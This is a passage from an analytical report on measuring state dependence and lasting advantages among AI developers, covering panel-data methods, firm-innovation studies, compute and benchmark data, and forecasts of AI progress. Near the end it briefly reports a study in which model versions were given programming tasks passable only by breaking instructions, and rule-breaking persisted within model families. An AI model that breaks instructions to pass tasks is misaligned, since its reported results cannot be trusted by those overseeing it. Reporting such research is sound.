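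Honoré and Weidner found a way to use the other developers too. They assign each possible history a number that depends on *γ* and *β*, chosen so that the average over histories is zero at the true *γ* and *β*, whatever the developer's strength. The simplest example, without covariates, assigns 1 to the history 1,1,0,0, −*e*^*γ* to 1,0,1,0, and 0 to everything else. Their contribution was a systematic search for such numbers, which finds them for the dynamic logit even when the covariate changes every quarter.

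A forecaster will also want to know what *γ* means in percentage points, and *γ* alone doesn't provide this. With a *γ* of 1.5, an advance raises the next chance of success from 50% to 82% for a middling developer, but only from 2% to 8% for a very weak one. It was a common belief that the average effect was out of reach without knowing the distribution of strengths. Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that four periods are enough. For a single developer, the logit formula implies

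effect of an advance = (*e*^*γ* − 1) × P(advance after a failure) × P(failure after an advance)

The product of those two probabilities is the chance of switching and then switching straight back, so its average across developers is the share of three-quarter histories that read 0,1,0 or 1,0,1. In the example with identical developers, that share is 10.24% and *e*^*γ* − 1 is 3.52. Multiplying them gives an average effect of 36 percentage points, which matches the gap between 68% and 32%. When developers have lasting differences but there is no state dependence, *γ* and the average effect are both 0.

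### How much ten developers could show

Ten developers followed for twelve quarters provide 30 separate windows of four quarters. If advances are independent coin tosses, each of the 16 possible histories is equally likely, and four of them are useful. The analyst can therefore expect about 7.5 informative windows, or 3.75 of each kind. The standard error of *γ* is

√(1/3.75 + 1/3.75) = 0.73

so the 95% interval is about ±1.4. An estimate of zero would be compatible with an advance multiplying the odds of the next one by four, or dividing them by four.

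With so few windows, an exact test is safer than this approximation, but it is just as discouraging. If seven windows are informative, the result is significant at the 5% level only if all seven are clustered, since a split at least as uneven as six to one occurs by chance one time in eight. Even if the true *γ* were 1.5, which is a large effect, the test would detect it only about 14% of the time. An 80% chance of detection would require about 94 windows, or 31 developers over the same three years.

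A 50% success rate, as in coin tosses, is also close to the best case for the test. A developer that succeeds 80% of the time produces an informative window only 10% of the time, instead of 25%, and a developer that always advances never produces one. OpenAI's long run of records would therefore contribute almost nothing to the test, even though this pattern prompted the question.

Using all twelve quarters at once recovers some of the information lost by cutting the histories into windows. If two histories have the same first result, last result and number of advances, the developer's strength cancels out as before, and each extra pair of back-to-back advances makes a history *e*^*γ* times as likely. With coin tosses, this narrows the interval to about ±0.8. An effect of 1.5 would then probably be detectable, but one that doubled the odds usually would not. Shorter periods would add observations,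 but a developer can't train a new frontier model every month, and months without a release would mostly reflect release schedules.

### Mislabelled quarters

These methods assume that the analyst knows in which quarters a developer advanced. Index revisions, missing scores and late releases will put some quarters in the wrong category. A single mislabelled quarter in the middle of a run splits the run in two, so random errors make state dependence look weaker. In the example with a *γ* of 1.5, mislabelling a random 10% of quarters would cut the ratio of clustered to alternating histories from 4.5 to 2.2, and the estimated *γ* to 0.8.

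Labelling errors can also create apparent state dependence. A switching model with smoothing will often label a weak quarter between two strong ones as part of the fast phase. This makes phases look persistent, so a test on those labels would partly detect persistence that the model added. To avoid this, each quarter's label should be based only on that quarter's data.

Errors in recorded outcomes can change a study's conclusions, as research on women's employment shows. Hyslop (1999) found that hidden differences between women became much less important once the model allowed shocks to persist from year to year, and he could not reject the hypothesis that having children was unrelated to the unobserved influences on work. Keane and Sauer (2009), in *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models*, extended the model to allow for errors in recorded employment status and found that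 a fairly small amount of error was enough to overturn Hyslop's conclusions. A list of the quarters in which an AI developer advanced is probably less reliable than employment records.

### Shocks that persist

The instruments and the conditional logit both require shocks to be independent from one quarter to the next. In the earlier drift example, developers switch between strong and weak for reasons unrelated to past results, but the conditional test would still show clustered histories to be about 1.5 times as common as alternating ones, which gives an estimated *γ* of 0.4. More data would make this false result more statistically significant. Arellano and Bond proposed a test for persistent shocks in continuous outcomes, but it isn't much use without a large panel.

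A related mistake is to assume that only the latest result matters. *The Specification of Dynamic Discrete-Time Two-State Panel Data Models* (Gørgens and Hyslop, 2019) compared models of poverty using 20 years of data on 5,248 Americans. In one model, the chance of being poor depended on the previous year, personal characteristics and hidden differences between people. It predicted that 70 people would be poor in all 20 years and 473 in none, but the actual numbers were 149 and 255. A second model let the chances of entering and leaving poverty depend on how long a person had already been in or out of it. Its predictions were much closer, at 136 and 336, but it needed 61 parameters instead of 18, which is more than any panel of AI developers could support.

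### Shocks that hit every developer

Shocks that the whole industry shares, such as new chips, can also look like state dependence. Suppose every developer has an 80% chance of advancing in each of two good quarters, then a 20% chance in each of two bad ones. A developer is then 16 times as likely to produce 1,1,0,0 as 1,0,1,0, even though past results have no effect on later ones. Twelve quarters contain only three separate four-quarter windows, so these shared shocks will not average out, however many developers there are.

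If gains are continuous, the analyst can remove a shock that affects all developers equally by subtracting the average across developers in each quarter. The conditional logit has no equally simple fix. If the odds of success vary by quarter, the two denominators no longer match and the developer's strength doesn't cancel out. Honoré and Kyriazidou acknowledge that their method rules out separate effects for each period, which is a serious limitation for AI because the pace of the whole field changed in 2024.

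### Covariates that respond to past success

An analyst might control for computing power to separate developers with more chips from developers with momentum. Most standard methods require strict exogeneity, meaning that a covariate is unrelated to the shocks of every period, past and future. This assumption fails if an unexpectedly successful release brings in revenue for new data centres, because the shock then affects later computing power. Economists call this influence of past outcomes on later covariates "feedback". Bonhomme argues that feedback is normal in economic data and that analysts routinely ignore it.

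If the model omits computing power, its assumption that only the latest result matters can fail. For example, an advance may bring in money for chips that take a year to arrive, so a success four quarters ago still affects today's chances. But including computing power removes from *γ* the part of state dependence that works through it.

Bonhomme recommends a weaker assumption, sequential exogeneity, under which shocks must be unrelated to past and present covariates but may influence future ones. In linear models, instruments from sufficiently old periods remain valid under this assumption. The survey also describes a result by Bonhomme, Dano and Graham for yes-or-no outcomes. In a logit with a yes-or-no covariate and unrestricted feedback, the data cannot determine the covariate's effect exactly, however long the histories. Shin (2026), in *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process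 and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, found that in models with both state dependence and feedback, the cancellation trick fails for any number of periods unless the analyst restricts the feedback or the starting conditions. This holds even if the covariate depends only on the previous quarter.

One option is to assume that the covariate responds to past results in the same way for every developer, whatever its hidden strength. The analyst can then reweight the data and use the methods for strictly exogenous covariates. This assumption seems doubtful for AI, since a failed model probably affects Meta's chip budget less than it affects the budget of a company that sells access to its models.

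Some analysts would try to avoid these complications by comparing developers before and after a large chip deal with developers that made no such deal. They would first check that the two groups had been progressing at similar rates. Bonhomme points out that similar earlier trends don't rule out feedback, because the check measures the change between two earlier periods, but the bias depends on how unusual the last period before the deal was. In a reanalysis of a job-training programme, the groups passed such a check and the estimates still differed substantially from those from a randomised experiment.

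### Settling for a range

When the data can't determine a single value of *γ*, the analyst can report every value compatible with them. Honoré and Tamer (2006) showed how to compute this set for models with hidden differences. For each candidate *γ*, the analyst checks whether some mix of weak and strong developers would produce all the observed history frequencies. The equations are linear in the unknown shares in the mix, so standard linear-programming software can find a solution or show that none exists. The candidates with a solution form the identified set. Aguirregabiria and Carro report that a later study of this kind obtained tight ranges for *γ* in its numerical examples.

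How informative the range is depends on the assumptions. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2022), in *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, give a simple example with one yes-or-no covariate and only a weak assumption about the random part. There, even unlimited data may show only that a coefficient is above zero, not its size. By contrast, in Bonhomme and colleagues' example of the logit with feedback, the range was wide with two periods but almost a single point with four.

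Torgovitsky (2019) also dropped the logit assumption. In this approach, each developer has two potential results every quarter, one that would follow an advance and one that would follow a failure, and the analyst observes only one of them. State dependence is the difference between the two.

The 68% and 32% example shows how assumptions narrow the range of possible effects. Half of the developers advanced last quarter, and 68% of them advanced again this quarter, compared with 32% of the other half. Nobody knows how the other half would have done after an advance, so if every developer had advanced last quarter, between 34% and 84% would have advanced this quarter. If every developer had failed to advance last quarter, the range would be 16% to 66%. Without further assumptions, the average effect of an advance could therefore be anywhere from −32 to +68 percentage points.

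If an advance never makes the next one less likely, the lower end rises to 0. If the developers that just advanced are also, on average, at least as likely to succeed as the others would be in the same position, the upper end falls to 36 points. The apparent state dependence could then be entirely spurious, entirely real or a mix of the two, and pairs of quarters can't narrow the range further. The first assumption could also be wrong, because a big advance might use up the easiest improvements and make the next one less likely.

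According to Bonhomme, Lee (2026) shows that when state dependence (*ρ*) differs between developers and outcomes are continuous, a short panel can't determine the average *ρ* but can still put finite limits on it.

Sampling error adds uncertainty beyond these ranges. With 30 windows and 16 possible histories, there are only about two windows per history on average, so the frequencies the analyst enters into the linear program are very imprecise.

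### Choosing a method

With about ten developers, it is sensible to start by reporting the pooled estimate, the estimate with developer effects and a bias-corrected version side by side. The conditional logit on whole histories can check these results without depending on the distribution of developers' strengths. Before trusting any of these methods, the analyst should simulate panels of the same size with known state dependence, common shocks and drift, and see what estimates each method produces. Better data on why particular models succeeded or failed would probably help more than a more elaborate estimator.

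| Method | Main assumptions | Data needed | What goes wrong with about ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression | No lasting differences | Two gains per developer | Too high, and more developers don't help |
| Developer effects with bias correction | Independent shocks, same process throughout | Long histories; at 20 quarters the uncorrected bias is still about −0.08 | Works best of the linear methods, but a change of pace can upset the correction |
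| Anderson and Hsiao | Independent shocks, accurately measured gains | Three gains each from hundreds of developers | Interval of about ±0.5 for *ρ* |
| Arellano and Bond | As for Anderson and Hsiao | Many more developers than instruments | 28 instruments for ten developers, so the bias returns |
| Wooldridge's probit | Normally distributed strengths given the first result, no feedback | First result, and covariates in every period | Too few developers to estimate or check the distribution |
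| Conditional logit | Logistic and independent shocks, no common shocks | Four quarters from developers that both advance and fail | About 7.5 informative windows, and an interval of ±1.4 for *γ* |
| Bounds | Chosen by the analyst, from very weak to strong | Accurate frequencies of whole histories | Wide ranges, with large sampling error on top |
| Models with feedback | Limits on how covariates respond to success, or a range instead of one value | Full histories of results and covariates | Four quarters with one yes-or-no covariate have 256 possible histories |

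## What panels of firms and AI developers show

Panels of ordinary firms provide much better evidence on state dependence than any AI data because they follow hundreds of firms for years. Peters used an annual survey of German firms and counted a firm as an innovator in any year it spent money developing or introducing new products or processes. The survey asked about actual launches over three-year periods, so answers from successive years would have overlapped and exaggerated persistence.

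| | Manufacturing, 1994–2002 | Services, 1996–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators that innovated again the next year | 89% | 71% |
| Non-innovators that started the next year | 16% | 17% |
| Gap | 72 points | 54 points |

Of the manufacturers that innovated in 1994, 66% did so every year until 2002. Only 39% would have if each had had an 89% chance of continuing each year. Of those that weren't innovating in 1994, 43% didn't start during that period, compared with the 28% expected if all had had the same chance of starting each year. These long streaks suggest lasting differences between firms, although they could also arise if each further year of experience made a firm more likely to continue.

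To separate the explanations, Peters fitted Wooldridge's probit model to 437 manufacturers and 282 service firms that had answered every year. Among these manufacturers, past innovators were 74 percentage points more likely to innovate than other firms. For a firm with average hidden strength, having innovated the year before raised the chance of innovating from 44% to 79%. This 36-point effect is almost half of the 74-point gap. Averaged over firms of all strengths, the effect was 23 points, or just under a third of the gap.

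Both figures come from the same fitted model. They differ because the panel contained many firms that were almost certain to innovate or almost certain not to, and whose chances hardly depended on whether they had innovated the year before. The averaged figure is better for forecasts about a whole group of developers.

State dependence was weaker in services, where it accounted for 13 or 8 percentage points of a 54-point gap. In manufacturing it was concentrated in research and development (R&D). Past R&D raised the chance of further R&D by about 50 points, but the effect was only 7 points for innovation without R&D. This fits the theory that firms continue R&D because they can't recover the cost of setting up a research department.

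### Why the method changes the answer

The estimates depend heavily on how the analyst treats hidden differences between firms. Arroyabe and Schumann (2022), in *On the Estimation of True State Dependence in the Persistence of Innovation*, found that state dependence explained about half of persistence when they used fixed effects, which make no assumption about how those differences are distributed. The more popular random-effects method, which assumes a distribution, gives estimates of 70–100%.

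Random effects can give a higher figure because any lasting difference between firms that the assumed distribution misses is counted as an effect of past innovation. Suppose the gap between past innovators and other firms is 70 points, and state dependence accounts for 35 of them. If a linear model captured only half of the lasting variation between firms, its estimate of state dependence would be 59 points, or 84% of the gap instead of 50%. Fixed effects tend to err in the other direction when histories are short, so if any of that bias remained after correction, an estimate of 50% would be too low.

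This estimate agrees with the upper figure from Germany partly by coincidence. Peters used random effects and still arrived at only 31–48%, so the data, the definition of innovation and the way of averaging must matter too. The definition certainly matters. *Are there differences in persistence across different innovation measures?* (2017) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2013 and found different degrees of state dependence in R&D, product innovation and process innovation.

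The choice of control variables mattered less. Peters added them in stages because past innovation could affect some of them, such as firm size. The estimate for a manufacturer of average hidden strength stayed between 33 and 36 points.

### How far these firms resemble AI developers

By the German definition, every leading AI developer innovates every year, so that definition would show no differences between them. The question for AI is why some developers get better results than others even though all of them spend continuously. The cost of setting up a research department can't explain this, because they have all already paid it.

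A closer parallel comes from a study of Dutch manufacturers by Raymond and colleagues, which Peters reviews. It found that innovating in one period did not in itself make a firm more likely to innovate in the next. But among firms that innovated continuously, higher sales from new products led to higher sales from new products later.

Frontier records also resemble patents in that only the first to arrive gets one. Patent studies found much less persistence than studies of spending. Malerba and Orsenigo examined manufacturers in six countries and found that many patented once and then stopped, while a small group of persistent patenters accounted for a large share of all patents. Geroski and colleagues found that British firms' patenting streaks lasted longer if they began with many patents, but that a streak did not become less likely to end as it went on. Peters concludes that patents measure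 the persistence of leadership more than the persistence of innovation. A panel of AI developers should therefore track frontier records separately from catching up. *Persistence in generating and adopting product innovations* (2016) similarly tested Colombian manufacturers separately for persistence in generating new products and in adopting them.

Ordinary firms often have to fund risky research from earlier profits, whereas AI developers raise large sums from investors, who can look up a model's benchmark scores. Investor funding could weaken state dependence, because a developer with no profits can still get money, or strengthen it, because one good model can attract far more money than a year's profits would provide.

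The German figure of a third to a half therefore doesn't carry over to AI. The German data are more useful for showing how much a simple comparison can overstate the effect of past success. The raw gap was two to three times the estimated effect in manufacturing and four to six and a half times in services. If OpenAI's streak of records reflects a similar mix of past success and lasting advantages, lasting advantages may explain most of it.

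### What 809 AI models show about developers

The largest dataset on AI developers covers individual models instead of developers' histories. Mertens and colleagues collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They left out reasoning models. Their regression was

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + *β* × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

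The period effect captures progress shared by the whole field, and the developer effect captures what stays constant about each developer. Ten major developers each had their own effect, and the other developers were grouped by the average compute of their models. The estimate of *β* was 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

Dividing a developer effect by *β* and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. Microsoft's effect was 1.41, and 10^(1.41/0.79) is about 61, so a Microsoft model scored as well as a small developer's model with about 61 times the compute. For DeepSeek, the multiple was only 2.3.

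Mertens and colleagues attribute 14–18% of the differences in performance between models to developers, although the share reached 34% in some subsamples. Compute explained 32% of the differences across all models and 45% among major developers' models. These are shares of the variation between models at any time, so they can't be compared with the German estimates, which are shares of persistence.

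Compute mattered most at the frontier, where it explained 80–90% of performance. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. In log-odds, the additional compute added 2.9, more than the total improvement of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3. These gains were partly offset by a loss of 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

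The estimates are least precise for some of the leading developers. OpenAI's estimated effect is equivalent to using about ten times the compute, but a rough 95% interval runs from one-fifth of the compute to more than 500 times as much. Anthropic's and xAI's effects are similarly uncertain. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so some of the compute figures are outside estimates. The regression therefore gives good evidence that some developers are more efficient than others, but little evidence on whether OpenAI is among the more efficient ones.

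Models from the same developer also varied widely in how efficiently they used compute. With developer and period effects removed, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the ratio was 186. Some of this variation is deliberate, because developers tune models for different purposes. But if much of it is luck, a single good or bad release is weak evidence about its developer's lasting strength and justifies only a small change to a long-run estimate.

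### Why the regression can't test for state dependence

The regression doesn't include a developer's earlier results, so it can't show whether a good model makes the next one better. It gives each developer one fixed effect for two and a half years, and anything that changed within that time goes into the residual. The developer effect may itself result from earlier success. If OpenAI hired excellent researchers because GPT-3 impressed them, the regression would count their work as a lasting advantage.

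Controlling for compute also hides any state dependence that works through compute. Suppose a surprisingly good model brings in enough revenue to triple the compute for its successor. At a *β* of 0.79, that raises the successor's log-odds by 0.38, enough to lift a score from 50% to 59%. The regression would count the whole gain as an effect of compute rather than of the earlier success.

The result that compute explains most of frontier performance doesn't show why some developers have more compute. Their earlier models may have succeeded, or they may have had rich owners all along. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models the first possibility with a simulation in which investors favour developers with high benchmark scores and the money pays for further research. Because the simulation assumes this link between success and funding, it can't be evidence for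 the link.

### Do developers catch up where they lag?

Raman and colleagues did follow developers over time. They used ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On scales of this kind, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The researchers looked at eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, from March 2024 to September 2026. They recorded an event whenever a developer's top-rated model changed, which gave them 106 events from 12 developers. For each event and category, they estimated

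improvement = developer–category effect + category–quarter effect + *β* × gap to the best rival

Here *β* was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.12. If the old model was 10 points further behind in a category, the new one improved by 4.8 points more. At least three explanations are possible, and they have different implications for a developer that has fallen behind.

The pattern could be regression to the mean, caused by chance errors in the old model's ratings. Raman and colleagues corrected for this noise, which lowered the slope only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and calculated each model's ratings from each half. Noise alone produced a slope of about 0.10. Noise in the voting is therefore probably not the main explanation, although these votes covered only four months and three of the eight categories.

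But luck can also affect the model itself. A training run may by chance produce a model that is weak at mathematics, and the votes will correctly reflect that. The next run will probably go better, even if the developer changes nothing. Splitting the votes can't detect this kind of luck because both halves are ratings of the same model. The 41-fold spread in efficiency suggests that such luck could be substantial.

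One of the researchers' own checks gives some support for this. When they compared categories within the same release, the slope rose to 0.95, so a category that lagged by 10 points more gained almost 10 points more. The slope would be roughly this high if each developer had a lasting profile of strengths and each model departed from it by chance. Short histories also push the slope towards 1, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

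**Imitation.** If developers catch up by copying the best rival, a stronger rival should lead to a better next model. Raman and colleagues tested this by separating the developer's own old score from the rival's:

new score = developer–category effect + quarter effect + 0.363 × old score − 0.078 × best rival's score

The rival's coefficient had a standard error of 0.116, so the data are compatible with no effect. At the upper end of the 95% interval, a rival that was 10 points stronger would raise the next model's score by about 1.5 points. This is evidence against imitation of a particular rival in a particular category. It is little evidence about methods that spread to everyone within a few months, because the quarter effect removes gains that all developers share.

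**Negative state dependence.** Success could make the next gain smaller if it uses up the easiest improvements. The coefficient of 0.363 on the old score is compatible with this, even though it is positive. If a model is 10 points above its developer's usual standing in a category, the next model will be 3.6 points above it on average, so some of the success carries over. But the gain between them will be 6.4 points smaller than usual. The same result is therefore positive state dependence in scores and negative in gains, so an analyst has to specify which is meant.

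The closest available estimate of state dependence among AI developers is 0.363, which is probably too low. It is based on 12 developers with about nine events each (106 in total), and the usual corrections for such short histories would raise it to between 0.5 and 0.6. Even the corrected figure could reflect a slow drift in developers' strengths rather than an effect of earlier models. The estimate was made to find out whether gaps came from weak developers or strong rivals, not to measure state dependence.

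The most plausible reading seems to be that the results of training runs regress to the mean, with some success carrying over from one run to the next. If so, a lagging developer should recover much of an unusual shortfall with its next model, but would still trail a rival with greater lasting strengths.

### Are developers getting closer together?

Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the top-rated model and the tenth fell by 53% from July 2024 to September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. This suggests that luck doesn't fully explain the narrowing, since regression to the mean alone doesn't bring competitors closer together when new lucky and unlucky models replace the old ones.

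Part of the narrowing could come from the growing number of models, because the tenth-best of 400 will usually be closer to the top than the tenth-best of 100. Voters may also find it harder to tell two very capable models apart in ordinary conversation. Meta's gap to the frontier on Epoch AI's scores fell from 13 points to 7 between March 2024 and August 2026, but Mistral AI's grew from 5.5 to 20.

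A crowded frontier could also weaken the link between success and revenue. On OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models, the models within 150 rating points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic. By a standard measure of concentration, traffic was spread across 2.7 times as many developers in August 2026 as in January 2025. If being close to the top is enough to attract customers, a developer loses less revenue when it loses the record. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the wider market may be less evenly divided.

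### Lasting strengths in particular skills

Developers differ in what their models do well, and some of these differences last. Raman and colleagues adjusted the ratings for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, and found that 29 of 104 developer-category pairs were either above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better than expected at creative writing. Some of this consistency arises because a developer may keep the same top model for several quarters. A developer with only four top models over the whole period would have a one in eight chance of staying on the same side of expectation in any given category by luck alone. If every developer were like that, luck would produce about 13 such pairs.

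The evidence is stronger where different measures agree, as they do about Google and coding:

- Raman and colleagues found that people rated Google's models relatively low for coding and mathematics, and relatively high for creative writing and long conversations.
- Ho and colleagues found that Google's models did worse than their overall capability predicted on a test of software repairs and better on a test involving images, the reverse of the pattern for Anthropic's models.
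- Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared scores on the same software test with scores on graduate-level science questions for 34 models. Google's models averaged 5.5 percentage points higher in science than their coding scores predicted, and Anthropic's averaged 6.9 points lower.

Each developer's average in the last comparison is based on only a few models, and individual models' scores typically differed from the prediction by about 8 points. Most of the scores also came from the developers themselves.

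A developer's profile can change quickly. Amin reports that DeepSeek went from 11 points above the predicted science score to 5 below it over four releases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13 points below the predicted score, but Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.5 above. A statistical model that gave each developer a fixed profile would miss such changes.

These differences matter for a general index because the mix of tests changes over time. If Epoch AI added several coding tests, Anthropic's scores could rise relative to Google's without any change in either company's models. An analyst might then mistake a change in the tests for momentum at Anthropic.

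### How often developers release models

The time between releases determines how many observations a panel can provide. The 12 developers in the LM Arena data changed their top-rated model 60 times in 2025, an average of once every 2.4 months per developer. Raman and colleagues counted another 41 changes in 2026. Because they required at least 56 days of ratings for each new model, these changes came from roughly the first seven months, or about one every two months per developer.

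Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) give another set of dates in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, for which they tested 44 versions of six model families. The intervals in the table are averages between the first and last version of each family.

| Model family | Versions | First and last release | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 10 | September 2025 to October 2026 | 1.4 months |
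| GPT (OpenAI) | 8 | April 2025 to September 2026 | 2.4 months |
| Gemini (Google) | 8 | June 2025 to October 2026 | 2.3 months |
| DeepSeek | 7 | March 2025 to September 2026 | 3.0 months |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 6 | July 2025 to October 2026 | 3.0 months |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | July 2025 to September 2026 | 3.5 months |

The figures are only a rough guide because they include small, cheap models and exclude versions no longer offered in late 2026.

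With release intervals like these, each developer has about one new top model per quarter, so dividing the panel into periods shorter than a quarter would add little information. Differences in release habits can also look like differences in persistence. If one developer gains 2.5 ECI points every two months and another gains 5 points every four months, both advance by 15 points a year. But the first beats its own record every quarter, while the second has some quarters with no advance.

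A panel built from changes in the top-rated model also leaves out failures. If a new model is worse than the old one, or the developer never releases it, the panel shows only a longer wait before the next change. An analyst therefore can't use the panel to compare what happens after successes with what happens after failures, but could test whether a large improvement shortens or lengthens the wait for the next one.

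### The missing study

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have estimated both state dependence and lasting differences in the capability of AI developers. Ozer and colleagues name both explanations, but they studied rule-breaking, and they tested only whether models from the same family resemble one another. They gave each version programming tasks that it could pass only by breaking the instructions. Family explained 31% of the variation between versions, compared with about 12% expected from six random groups. This suggests that something persists within families. It could be a lasting feature of the developer's methods, or it could be state dependence, with each version inheriting its behaviour from the one before. The researchers did not test for state dependence because they did not observe how developers trained the models.

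A direct test could use the unexplained differences in efficiency between models from the same developer. If a model does much better than its compute and developer predict, and the surprise is mostly luck, the surprise is close to the outside event needed to tell the two explanations apart. The analyst would then check whether the developer's next model had more compute than usual, treating compute as an outcome instead of a control. Suppose the growth in compute from one model to the next typically varies by a factor of three. With 100 pairs of successive models, the analyst would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect in which a tenfold surprise in efficiency led to 1.7 times as much compute for the next model.

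There may already be enough releases for such a test, but not enough compute figures. Costa's audit found no compute estimate for any closed system released in 2026, and most frontier models are closed. Estimates of the compute used for each flagship model would therefore do more to settle the question than another year of benchmark scores.

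## Causes that could bring the next shift, and how forecasts have fared

The record contains too few changes of pace to show when the next one will come. Forecasters can instead look for causes that affect capability only after a delay, and for signals outsiders can measure in the meantime.

### Slower growth in computing power

Whitfill and colleagues derive how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor *A*, which measures how well developers use that compute. Developers improve *A* by running experiments, which need compute *E* of their own:

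growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

The exponent *λ* sets how much extra experiments help, and *β* sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. The growth rate of *A* settles down when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as *E*. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute, then

growth of horizon = *e* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

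where both growth rates are logarithmic and *e* is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute. The researchers put *e* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, so the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic rate would halve, and a horizon that had doubled every four months would double every eight.

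To estimate *e*, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

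Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. The formula then predicts that a horizon of one working month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the same milestone would come seven years later than under the simple trend.

Growth in compute might slow because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Edelman and Ho, estimates how long each kind of project takes.

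| What limits a developer's compute | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

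Lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion at once, so they build in stages and wait to see the returns from each. Edelman and Ho calculate that OpenAI's compute, then worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, would reach a trillion dollars around 2035 instead of 2030. That expansion adds less than two years of lead time, so most of the five-year delay comes from their assumption that delays accumulate from stage to stage.

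These lead times also help forecasters, because a cut in construction plans would appear one to three years before the missing compute could affect a model. Chip sales give a shorter warning. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023. Leading developers' budgets don't yet show the expected slowdown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho started from.

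The main reason to doubt the link between compute growth and AI progress is that capability growth sped up in 2024 while growth in chip sales slowed. Whitfill and colleagues' derivation relies on compute and time horizons both having grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, but METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024. Slower compute growth would probably still slow progress, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the formula implies. The model also assumes that a shortage of compute, not of researchers, limits progress, so it excludes the possibility that AI could speed up research without more chips.

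### Reinforcement learning running out of room

Some forecasters think the fast pace since 2024 was always going to be temporary. When developers began training reasoning models, reinforcement learning used only a small part of their training compute, so they could scale it up many times without a much larger budget. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of that compute, it can grow no faster than the total budget.

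Suppose reinforcement learning started at 1% of training compute in September 2024 and grew 20-fold a year, while total training compute grew fourfold. Reinforcement learning's share would increase fivefold each year, to 5%, then 25%, and would reach 100% in the summer of 2027. Its growth would then have to fall from 20-fold to fourfold a year. If the share had started at 3%, it would reach 100% around November 2026. These numbers are invented, but they show that even someone who accepts the argument can't date the slowdown without knowing the starting share.

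If growth returned to its old pace, horizons would keep lengthening from the higher level they had already reached. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, they would be about ten times longer than on the old trend. Starting from 40 hours, they would reach about 130 hours after another year at the slower pace, or 400 at the recent one.

The best signal would be the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning, but developers rarely publish it. METR saw such data at Anthropic, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. A slowdown would probably appear in scores soon, perhaps within one or two model generations.

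Results from 2025 suggest that reinforcement learning moderately sped up progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen good arguments that much larger training runs could bring time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached just over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. The larger runs had not produced any very large jumps. If reinforcement learning explained the whole speedup, progress would slow by about a third once its contribution ended.

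The expected slowdown had not clearly arrived by November 2026, when Faisal's article put the doubling time at 3.6 months. Forecasters who made the argument early in the year expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027, so they could still be right. But another source of growth could hide it. If AI began to speed up research just as the gains from reinforcement learning ran out, the trend in scores might not change, and nobody could tell from the scores whether the argument had been right.

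### A shortage of new ideas

A successful method could also slow later progress by drawing researchers away from other work. Lu, Bao and colleagues looked for this effect in 7.2 million computer-science papers published from 1990 to 2025 (*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, 2026).

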